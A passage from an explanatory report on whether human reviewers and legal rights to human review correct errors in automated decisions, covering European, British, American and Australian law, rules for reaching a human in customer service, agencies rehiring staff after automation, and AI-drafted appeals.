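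In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues for human overseers only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the given case. This seems too strict if it means that an office without such proof should have no reviewers. In Allegheny County, no study had shown that staff would catch wrong scores before the program produced any, and full automation would have passed every one of those errors on to families. A sensible reading is that the agency must show that its reviewers work. Until it has that evidence, it should keep them but not count them as a safeguard when deciding whether the software is safe enough to use.

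Approval in advance has limits too. An agency can choose tests that its system is likely to pass, and elected representatives may approve a harsh system because they expect it to save money. Software and staff also change after approval, so the agency would need to update its evidence regularly.

### When reviewers do add accuracy

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the software lacks. The hotline staff had the telephone call and the original records, while participants in laboratory studies usually had little information beyond what the program had. *Man and machine* describes a similar difference among judges. Adding information to a model made it better at predicting the decisions of judges who outperformed an algorithm, but worse at predicting the decisions of judges who did less well. This suggests that the better judges were using the information and the others were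 influenced by something else, so giving everyone the same power to override the system may not be the best policy.

It also helps if a reviewer can check an answer against a document, and software can make this easier. One example is the review of default judgments, which a court can issue when someone who has been sued does not respond. There may then be no one to point out that the creditor's papers are incomplete. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the legal requirements, such as evidence of who owns the debt. Those with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents were 6.0% more accurate on average than those without one, and spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

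The gain is modest, and the study provides little evidence of how reviewers would cope if the assistant became unreliable. But here the AI helped reviewers find evidence instead of giving them a verdict to approve. In the earlier example, if each case took a quarter less time, the same ten people could properly check 640 cases instead of 480.

Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. The bankers and recruiters in the Commission's study complained that they got no feedback on this, and without it they couldn't tell a good override from a bad one. A benefits office could fairly easily tell its staff what happened to their decisions on appeal, but it would also have to recheck some decisions that nobody appealed.

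Ben's adviser at the job centre had his bank statement in front of her, so she was better placed than most of the reviewers in these experiments, but she had no power to act on it.

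## Do legal rights to human review work?

Legal rights to human review help some people, but most of these rights have gaps that an institution can legally exploit. Some apply only if no human took part in the decision, so an organisation may try to avoid them by adding an employee who barely looks at each case. Others let people talk to an employee who, like Ben's adviser, may have no power to change anything. The better-designed rights cover fewer people, and most are too new for their results to be judged.

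### Europe's rule and the word "solely"

The best-known right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards, so benefit claimants' rights vary from country to country.

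A decision can fall outside Article 22 if an official approves the software's output, but judges can look at what the official actually did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The drivers established this only on appeal and with a union's support, and few people would go that far over a refused phone contract.

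Later that year the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a different way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would owe her an explanation, and it didn't understand how SCHUFA had reached the score.

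The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to claim that a human made the decision when a bank clerk always follows the score. But staff at the credit agency can correct the score, not grant the loan, so the applicant may still have to reapply to the lender. The court also didn't define how much a lender must rely on the score to count as relying on it "strongly". A bank that follows a low score 95% of the time almost certainly qualifies, but it's unclear whether one that follows it 60% of the time does.

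In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, in a separate bill from its changes to the EU's AI Act. The new wording would set out when organisations may automate a decision, and would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. Companies would be more certain of what they may do, and customers could still contest the result, but more people would have to complain to get a human review.

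### An explanation isn't a correction

To contest a decision, a person usually needs to know which fact to dispute. The Court of Justice considered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began when a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. An explanation like that could have helped Timothy, whose Universal Credit claim went wrong because the software split his rent evenly.

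A company can't refuse disclosure just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. The customer may therefore never see the material. Someone with only a €10 contract at stake also has little reason to go to court.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously harmed by a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk AI system. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, such as those for benefits or hiring. People can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the article doesn't require anyone to change the decision. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can override or stop them, and it mentions automation bias by name. Organisations that use the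 systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were mostly due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems used in areas such as benefits and credit, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 relies on the same definition of high risk, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

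The postponement may matter less than the Act's definition of AI. According to the Act's preamble, the definition leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging and much of Universal Credit's calculation, so a right limited to AI would have missed some of the worst failures so far. The GDPR does cover simple programs of this kind.

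### Couriers and social media users

Two narrower European laws apply even when a decision isn't based "solely" on automated processing. One, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation even of decisions that software only supported, and the platform must provide a contact person to discuss them. If a worker requests a review of an important decision, the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

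The directive also requires that reviewers have the authority to override the software, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. A rule like this might have made a difference in the Polish job centres, where some managers banned overrides. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

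The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest online platforms to give specific reasons when they ban a user and to accept complaints for at least six months. Platforms may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. Jasmine Ault, whose appeal Meta closed within minutes, would have had a strong case under these rules, but they don't cover her because she lives in Toronto.

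Even in the EU, a complaint procedure can be of little use. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, a human could review every complaint and still have no more information than the software had. Users can take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

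### Britain relaxes the rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation no longer has to fit its automated decision into one of the three exceptions and can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. But it must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

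Allowing companies to automate openly has some merit. The old rule encouraged them to collect consent that customers could hardly refuse, or to add a reviewer who did very little, and a company that may automate openly has less reason to do either. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so on paper a token reviewer shouldn't be enough to take a decision out of that category. However, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and a loose definition would bring the loophole back.

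The relaxation also makes people depend more on safeguards that apply after the decision, which protect only people who ask for them. Most people don't, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed. Ben did ask, and a person looked at his bank statement. A right to human intervention would help him only if the DWP had to send him to someone with the authority to disregard the earnings feed.

### American benefits and due process

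The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. People on benefits can rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process instead. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this guarantee requires an agency to give welfare recipients notice and a fair hearing before it stops their payments.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula Idaho used to set their care budgets. Idaho had cut many of the budgets, and when people asked how it had calculated the new figures, it called the formula a trade secret. The lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. Idaho had discarded much of its data as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the results were arbitrary and that the state had violated due process.

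In 2024 a second federal judge reached a similar conclusion about TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, whose eligibility software had dropped people who still qualified. He ruled that the state had broken Medicaid law and denied them due process. He wrote that people entitled to cover should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it.

Both were class actions, so they could change the system for people who had never complained. That is a big advantage over an individual right to human review, which would have sent each person in Idaho to an official using the same bad formula. But each case took about four years to reach judgment, a long time for someone who needs daily care or a prescription. Due process also binds only governments, so it doesn't help a customer locked out by a company. And judges don't always look beyond the formal procedure, as the MiDAS supervisors'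 immunity showed.

Several states now require human review when their own agencies use AI. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that lawmakers may mistake a human's presence for human judgement. In his own research, he found that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers and then missed even obvious errors, a problem that a statute does not address if it only requires a reviewer.

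### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" review

A Colorado law of May 2026 sets a broader rule for companies. It covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. A lender is still covered if a clerk gives the final approval, as long as the software had a real effect on the result. After an unfavourable decision, the company has 30 days to provide further information. The person can then ask to see and correct the data, and request a "meaningful" human review.

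But the company has to grant that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The rules let it weigh the possible harm to the consumer against the cost of a review, the technical difficulty and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence, which should discourage the weakest excuses. Still, a lender that has dismissed its experienced staff can truthfully say it has few people qualified to do reviews, so the rule might protect consumers least at the companies that have automated the most.

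Businesses have complaints too. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the state had not estimated the cost of complying. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or a grace period or staged deadlines instead. The state had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but he pointed out that the promise doesn't bind it later.

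The complaint about timing is fair, because Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January, about six weeks later. Training reviewers properly takes longer than that, and a company in a hurry is more likely to appoint token reviewers. A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues, so some companies may get more time.

### Australia's unfinished reform

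After the Royal Commission on Robodebt, the Australian government promised to write general rules for automated decisions by its agencies, and it held a public consultation on them from November 2024 to January 2025. Meanwhile, parliament passed a much smaller reform. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information they use. People can learn from a privacy policy that software might make decisions about them, but the policy won't show whether it has done so or give them anyone to complain to.

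General rules could usefully settle the even more basic question of whether a computer's output counts as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off the interest on his tax debt. The tax office later said that no official had decided to do so. Most of the judges agreed that there was no decision without a mental process, so he couldn't hold the office to its letter.

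British law treats changes that result from the Universal Credit earnings feed similarly. A right to challenge decisions is of little use if the law doesn't recognise that a decision was made. Parliament can fix this by legislating that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Australian social security law already did this during Robodebt, which shows that the fix, though sometimes necessary, is far from enough.

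### Fifteen minutes to reach a person

Laws on customer service cover the earlier step of reaching a person at all. In August 2024 the White House announced that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would start work on a national rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. No proposal appeared, according to the consumer advocate's blog post *every customer should have the right to reach a human*.

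California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. Companies can still have chatbots answer first, but they may not present them as human or make them the only option. New York City proposed its own rule three weeks later, and Spain had passed a customer service law in December 2025.

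| | California | New York City (proposed) | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with national revenue above $500 million a year | Businesses serving the city's consumers, with exceptions such as airlines and national banks | Large companies and providers of basic services such as energy |
| Reaching a person | Within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | A one-step transfer, or instructions for reaching someone later | 95% of calls answered within three minutes on average |
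| Start | 1 January 2027 | Not yet adopted | Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt |

California's limits on waiting times leave companies some leeway. A company has to make a good-faith effort to meet them, and according to National Law Review, it can pass this test by following commercially reasonable standards, even if some customers wait longer. The rules also excuse delays caused by system failures or unforeseen emergencies, and delays in answering inquiries sent by email, web form or voicemail. Once a customer has reached an agent, the company should keep each further wait below 15 minutes and the total wait below an hour.

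The exemptions in California's AB 1609 leave out some people who need the law most. It exempts credit bureaus, whose records people can't avoid by switching companies. A company that had no telephone line at the start of 2026 doesn't have to open one, though it must still let customers ask for a person on the channels it offers. The duty to offer a person applies only during regular business hours, according to Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026).

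A proposed New York City rule would presume that a company is deceiving its customers if it gives them no way to reach a human, and the company would have to rebut that presumption. The city originally planned a hearing for 19 November but seems to have moved it to 18 December, which Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives as the date of both the hearing and the deadline for comments. The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

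Spain's law also generally requires companies to deal with a complaint within 15 working days. This gives them a reason to resolve complaints as well as answer the phone, since reaching an agent quickly does little for a customer who gets the wrong answer.

### The cost of a human, and the risk

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1609 because it thought a fixed time limit would push agents to end calls quickly, PYMNTS reports. For example, ten agents who spend ten minutes on each call can handle 60 calls an hour. If 66 customers call every hour, the queue grows by six an hour, and after two and a half hours a new caller waits 15 minutes. To keep up, the company can hire an eleventh agent, or the ten can cut each call to about nine minutes.

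Nine minutes may be enough to deal with a lost parcel but not a disputed bill, so customers with complicated problems would lose most. The law lets the company avoid rushing calls by booking those it can't fit in for the next business day. A regulator could also check how often customers call back about the same problem, which would expose agents who end calls without solving it.

Technology shouldn't be a great obstacle. Salesforce says its AI agent can transfer a customer to an employee on request, and the employee sees the same screen. The ongoing expense is staff, and Adam Levitin, a Georgetown law professor, warns that companies may pass this cost on in higher prices (National Law Review). Customers who never need help would then pay for those who do. That may be reasonable, as with insurance, but a company with low prices and poor service might suit some people better.

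The chamber's other objection, that handling account problems by telephone creates security risks, is harder to answer. An agent who can reset a password for the real owner can also reset it for a thief with a convincing story. Steven Romet's stolen driving licence caused him much the same kind of trouble in the Netherlands. A company that heeds Levitin's other warning and gives its agents more authority also makes them more useful to criminals.

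Companies can reduce the risk without taking that authority away. They could let an agent cancel a wrong charge immediately but require a second employee's approval to change the address on an account. A bank could also send a notice to the old address and wait a few days before making the change. These checks slow down honest customers too, and they work badly for someone who has lost access to every contact detail on file.

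### Does the agent have any authority?

California's law doesn't seem to address Levitin's main worry, that the human agent may have to follow a script. Nothing in Fox Rothschild's list of what companies must do requires the agent to be able to solve the problem. A company could comply by employing a few hundred people to repeat the chatbot's answers within 15 minutes. The wasted wages would give it some commercial reason not to, but an agent who calms callers down may still cost less than one who grants refunds.

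The New York proposal goes slightly further: it would bar a business that advertises customer service from repeatedly sending people to useless menus or giving them irrelevant or wrong answers. It is less clear what would happen if a human agent understood a complaint but had no power to act on it. In a blog post, the consumer advocate asks for a person "with the authority to make a decision". Legislators can require this, as the Platform Work Directive does for the people who oversee software.

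A law could require the first agent either to correct the mistake or to pass the case to a named office that can, with a deadline for the decision. Not every agent would then need the authority to do everything. Ben's adviser offered him a technical investigation with no date. Under such a rule, she would have had to tell him who would decide and by when.

### Who enforces the right?

Only public prosecutors can enforce California's AB 1609, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. According to National Law Review, customers may be able to sue over a violation under the state's general law on unfair competition, but a lawsuit is a lot of effort for a dispute over a telephone call.

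New York's proposed fines could be large enough to deter companies if each trapped customer counts as a separate violation. If a chatbot saves a company about 70 cents by keeping a conversation away from an employee, the first fine of $525 would cancel the savings from 750 conversations, so the city would have to catch only one offence in 750 to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If the city instead treated a faulty chatbot as a single violation, however many people it had trapped, a large company would hardly notice the fine.

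Catching even one in 750 takes staff. As of March 2026, New York's consumer agency was taking six months to turn a complaint into an investigation, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani’s Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026), and the mayor's preliminary budget cut its funding by 8.5%. Since then, WilmerHale has reported plans to add 71 posts to the agency's staff of 450 and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists.

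The agency can achieve a lot when it acts. In September the delivery company DoorDash agreed, in a settlement with the agency, to pay $115 million to more than 260,000 workers whom it had allegedly underpaid or paid late. That is about $440 each, too little for most of them to justify hiring a lawyer. The mayor also supports a bill, the POWER Act, that would let individuals and non-profit groups sue over unfair or unlawful business practices. Businesses fear a wave of lawsuits, and some claims would no doubt be trivial, but customers would no longer depend entirely on the regulator having time to act.

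### Almost nobody counts

There is little good evidence on how often people use these rights. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many people ask for human intervention under Article 22, or how many of them get a different answer. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases show that a determined person can win a point of law, but not how many others may have asked and got a standard reply. Even if these figures were published, a low number of requests could mean either that the software makes few mistakes or that people don't know they can object.

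The DSA is better in this respect because platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how long they take to decide them and how often they reverse a decision. These figures have the same weakness as an insurer's overturn rate.

New York's rule could produce unusually detailed evidence. Businesses would have to compile yearly totals and keep logs for three years showing whether each automated conversation offered a transfer, whether the customer used it, and whether they then reached a person, joined a queue or got another way to make contact. A regulator could then see, for the first time, where a particular company's customers get stuck before reaching an employee.

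The logs would show much less about what happened next. Suppose that 1,000 customers ask for a person and 900 get one, but the agents can correct only 90 of the 300 mistakes those customers report. The transfer rate is 90%, but 70% of the reported mistakes remain. To track corrections, the city could ask businesses to record whether the agent changed anything, and call a sample of customers a month later to check that the correction had lasted.

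## Can people regain the ability to intervene once it has been lost?

People can partly regain the ability to intervene. An institution with enough money can put staff back on the phones within months. Staff need longer to relearn how to spot errors, and someone still has to give them the authority to correct them. None of the recent reversals clearly gave staff that authority. Some of the people affected are using AI to argue their own case instead of waiting for officials to return.

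### Bringing the staff back

The quickest reversal came at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank announced that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer service workers. According to ITPro, the bank justified the cut by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union also took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal. Within weeks the bank apologised and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, Information Age reported.

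Even the bank's own figure, a saving of 2,000 calls a week, was a weak argument for cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls per worker per working day. If an agent normally takes 40 calls a day (an invented but modest number), the bot had saved the work of ten people. The mistake was easy to undo because the bank could offer the workers their existing jobs. It was also small, since the bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff.

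The return to human customer service at Klarna, the Swedish payments firm, was smaller than the headlines suggested. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that cutting costs had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers could always reach a human. But Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that the new scheme had only two freelance agents so far, and that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left. Klarna had also never stopped using human agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" it still used through outside contractors and hoped to eventually replace with the freelancers. When a tech writer tested the chatbot in 2024, it quickly passed him on to one of the contractors' agents.

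Services Australia, the renamed department that ran Robodebt, is a better test. By early 2024 its customers had great trouble reaching anyone. Callers to Centrelink, its welfare service, waited almost 32 minutes on average in the year to March 2024, up from 21 the year before, SBS reported. Millions more heard only a recording that plays when the lines are too busy. The agency hired thousands of people, trained them by April, and first set them to work on the backlog of claims, according to The Nightly's *‘Huge concern’: Unanswered calls to Centrelink and Medicare hit 11 million*. The minister, Bill Shorten, had promised to "bring the humans back into human services", according to The Sector's *Child Care Subsidy claims processed faster, new performance data shows*. The 2024–25 budget then provided A$1.8 billion for service delivery, including money for 4,030 staff that year and 3,530 the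 next (Department of Social Services).

Shorten's successor, Katy Gallagher, published these before-and-after figures:

| | January–March 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to process a claim for paid parental leave | 31 days | 3 days |
| Time to process a single parent's claim | 66 days | 19 days |
| Wait on the phone, social security and welfare | 28 min 38 s | 23 min 31 s |
| Wait on the phone, health customers | 26 min 13 s | 12 min 28 s |
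| Congestion messages | 4,385,399 | 465,532 |

Claims improved far more than welfare calls, partly because the new staff started on claims. Phone service also improved more than the modest fall in the wait suggests. Callers who get a congestion message never join the queue, so letting almost four million more calls through should have made the queue longer, but it got shorter. Total calls handled fell that year even though more people got through, because the agency counts a call that ends in a congestion message as "handled". Services Australia's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) explains in a footnote that these calls count because the caller reached the automated menu.

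There is no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from better online services or changes in demand. Still, adding staff is the most obvious explanation for such a large change in a year. The figures don't show whether more wrong decisions were corrected. A single parent whose claim takes 19 days instead of 66 is much better off, but she may still reach an agent who can only read the calculation back to her. The agency has introduced a channel for legal advocates to get direct help for vulnerable clients. This seems closer to recourse, but the annual report's opening review gives no results for it.

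After cutting staff in 2025, the US Social Security Administration tried to restore contact with the public without replacing the staff it had cut. It moved more than 2,000 employees from claims processing and visitor services to its national telephone line. In June 2026 its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress that the average wait had fallen from 42 minutes to under five, according to Federal News Network's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026).

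The improvement is probably real but smaller than it sounds. The 42-minute figure comes from the worst month on record (The Daily Upside, *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*, 2026). The agency also leaves out time spent waiting for a callback. Its inspector general found that callers who accepted a callback in the 2025 financial year waited over 100 minutes on average, compared with an average of 15 minutes when callbacks were excluded.

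The agency reports that its backlog of initial disability claims has fallen by 32%, even though critics expected claims work to suffer when staff moved to the phones. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, finds such gains hard to believe after the staff cuts and suspects that the commissioner chose flattering measures. If the agency's numbers are accurate, it will have shown that an office can reopen its telephone lines with fewer people, but neither side has published anything about whether callers get errors fixed.

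### What a firm forgets

These institutions still had experienced people, or could train new ones in work that colleagues were still doing. Recovering is harder when nobody does the work any more. A Finnish company found this out by accident, and Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed its accountants for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018).

The firm kept accounts for other companies, including records of fixed assets such as machinery, cars and buildings. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over several years, but Finnish tax rules and accounting rules can require different schedules, so someone has to track the difference. For about a decade a specialised program tracked it and produced finished tax reports. In 2015 the firm replaced its accounting systems with a more general one that left staff to do much of the work by hand.

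The accountants could not say what the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one had done. "We kind of did not even know it," one of them said. Somebody dismissed one function as a luxury, but it had allocated the differences between the tax and accounting figures. The staff discovered that nobody had done this for two years only when the balance sheet didn't add up.

The accountants did recover. They read the regulations, attended courses and wrote manuals for each other. They copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and worked backwards from it. They could still open the old program to check their new calculations against its past results. For the hardest cases, they paid for advice from the company whose software they had just dropped. One accountant, who used to do mostly ordinary bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked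 it.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a second study of the same firm, draws on 25 interviews to explain why nobody had seen the problem coming. A whole organisation had lost its skills through lack of practice, as reviewers of individual decisions can, even though it had taken precautions. One accountant was responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, and the program could explain its reasoning. But because the program was always right, the accountants tuned out of the training and hardly ever opened the explanations. The study describes a loop in which relying on the software makes staff complacent. They stop following what it does, keeping up with the rules and checking the results, which makes them rely on it even more. Since the output stayed correct, neither the accountants nor their managers had any sign that skills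 were being lost.

One accountant had never learned the skill, because she joined after the program arrived. An office that waits fifteen years before asking staff to use their own judgement again may have only people like her. The Finnish firm still had someone who remembered how to do the work manually, and it could look up old cases.

This evidence comes from only one firm, and the first study's main findings rest on three people. The firm's accountants also weren't hearing complaints from the public. But a benefits office that wants its caseworkers to judge claims again would likewise need someone who remembers how, records of how colleagues dealt with odd cases, and software that staff can still examine. The records of odd cases may be lost first. The Dutch official who telephoned a dean about a student probably never wrote down his reasoning, and a database with no field for it can't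 preserve it.

Contracts and budgets also make it harder to regain the ability to intervene. Indiana and IBM sued each other after the state ended their contract early. Some people who had lost Medicaid seem never to have returned to the program, even after caseworkers came back. A finance ministry may also count the savings from automation before anyone knows whether the system works, which makes rehiring look like new spending. The Social Security Administration hopes to fill 1,000 posts this year, but the staff union expects the agency to lose 2,000 people.

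### A test to apply before the staff leave

If recovery is this awkward, an organisation should ask what it will lose before it automates a job. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a formal way to do this. They work at Santander's AI research lab, but the proposal isn't the bank's official policy.

A job has to pass five gates in order. Automating it must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The other gates score four risks from 0 to 1, and each score must stay below 0.70:

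| Gate | Risk | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Losing knowledge that staff have but nobody has written down | Keep the human |
| 3 | Having no fallback when the software fails | Keep the human |
| 4 | Regulators later demanding human oversight | Software acts, a human supervises |
| 5 | Losing the trust of customers and staff | Software assists, a human decides |

A job that fails the first gate also stays with a human. A job that passes all five gates still needs a human supervisor if the weighted average of the four risks reaches 0.60, so that a combination of moderate risks can also trigger supervision.

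The method scores lost knowledge as 0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*, where *κ* is how far rules can capture the job, *IR* is how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild, and *CM* is how much depends on it. A senior role with *κ* = 0.41, *IR* = 0.44 and *CM* = 0.64 scores about 0.56 and passes this gate. In the paper's examples, typing in invoices passes every gate, so the software does it. A senior review of system designs scores 0.80 for lost knowledge, so a person keeps it.

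The protocol also covers whole processes, since a series of sensible small decisions can leave nobody who understands the full process. It calculates the share of working time that the organisation has automated, and warns of "automation debt" at 80% or more. For example, if a benefit claim used to take a caseworker 60 minutes and software now does 50 minutes of that work, the share is 83% and the warning appears.

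A regulator's requirement for human involvement at any step cancels the warning. This exception seems to me to be the weakest part of the design.

If the ten remaining minutes are for a legally required human review, the process counts as safe even if the reviewer approves everything she sees. Reviewers in Allegheny County partly justified that trust, but the staff who supposedly reviewed Uber's dismissals did not.

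Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works. Its weights and thresholds come from discussions inside the lab, and the example jobs are stylised. Rodríguez Arias and his co-authors are checking it against past automation decisions but have no results. They also haven't measured whether two analysts would score the same job alike, and they acknowledge that a company could adjust the settings to justify a cut it had already decided on. More importantly for recourse, none of the gates tests whether a customer could still get a mistake corrected. The protocol treats harm to customers mainly as a legal risk or as damage to the bank's reputation, so a job whose loss would hurt a few people who complain quietly might pass.

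### An advocate for forty dollars

The second route is to give the person better help without changing the institution. A language model can read a refusal letter, find the relevant rule and draft a reply in minutes. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool by the software engineer Holden Karau, does this for Americans whose insurer has refused to pay for treatment. Claimable, a company that charges about $40 per appeal, has reported that roughly 80% of its appeals succeed.

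Claimable's success rate is weak evidence that its tool helps, because Medicare Advantage insurers already reverse about 81% of the refusals that people appeal, presumably most of them without any such help. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Claimable's customers have different insurers and illnesses, but almost any competent letter would probably have a high success rate.

The tools could do more good by increasing the number of appeals. If cheap help doubled the roughly 470,000 appeals a year against Medicare Advantage refusals, and only half of the extra ones succeeded, appeals would change about 235,000 more refusals each year.

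Better evidence comes from complaints about banks and credit bureaus to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment*, Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim (2024) ran detection software on hundreds of thousands of these complaints and found that those a language model had probably helped to write were more likely to end with an offer of relief. People who use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, and detectors make mistakes. But Shin and Kim also ran experiments in which people read complaints with and without ChatGPT's edits, and readers were more willing to offer compensation for the edited versions. Such editing could help people who have a good case but write badly, though it also means that wording influenced readers even when the facts were the same.

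Sellers of such tools can exaggerate. DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting parking fines and later advertised itself as a "robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In February 2025, the commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000.

A tool can also lead people to bring cases they can't win. In August 2025 the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that the bank workers' union had used, dealt with a dismissal claim that a man had prepared with ChatGPT. He had filed it more than two years after the 21-day deadline. A human adviser would probably have told him early on that he was too late.

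### When everyone has one

AI tools have made it easier to complain. The same tribunal's caseload has risen steeply, and its president, Adam Hatcher, has named these tools as one reason. Courts also have to deal with precedents that AI has invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about material that AI made up, and by the end of 2025 it held more than 500, many of them involving people without a lawyer. A judge or an opponent has to spend time looking up each false citation.

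Machine-written complaints are common even where nobody reports being overwhelmed by them. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. Many of these people would have complained without a language model, so the estimate doesn't show how many complaints were extra.

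Even a fairly small increase in complaints can overwhelm an office with a fixed staff. Suppose an ombudsman has 20 caseworkers who each close ten complaints a month, just enough for the 200 that arrive. If AI raises the number to 300, the backlog grows by 100 a month. After a year 1,200 people are waiting, and a new complaint takes six months to reach a caseworker, even if the person wrote it without AI. If the letters are also longer and each takes a fifth more time, caseworkers close fewer and the backlog grows faster.

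The ombudsman could hire ten more people, but letting software sort or answer the complaints is cheaper. Sorting may be harmless if a person still decides the cases. If software answers the complaints, the complaints process has the same problem it was meant to fix. Banned Instagram users suspect that Meta handles their appeals this way. A customer's program then exchanges polite, well-organised messages with a company's program, while the wrong charge stays on the account.

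Charging a fee or shortening the permitted length would reduce the volume of submissions but would also deter the people the tools were meant to help. A structured form might work better. People could state on it which fact is wrong and which document proves it, and a caseworker could check that quickly whether a person or a software tool had filled it in.

### Does an advocate help if nobody can say yes?

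People who are optimistic about using AI as an advocate point out that the wealthy have always had someone to write their letters. A program that can apply the regulations could repeatedly encourage people without an adviser to keep going, as Timothy's adviser encouraged him.

Sceptics reply that a better letter would not have helped Ben or Tammy Dobbs, because the official in front of them had no power to change the result.

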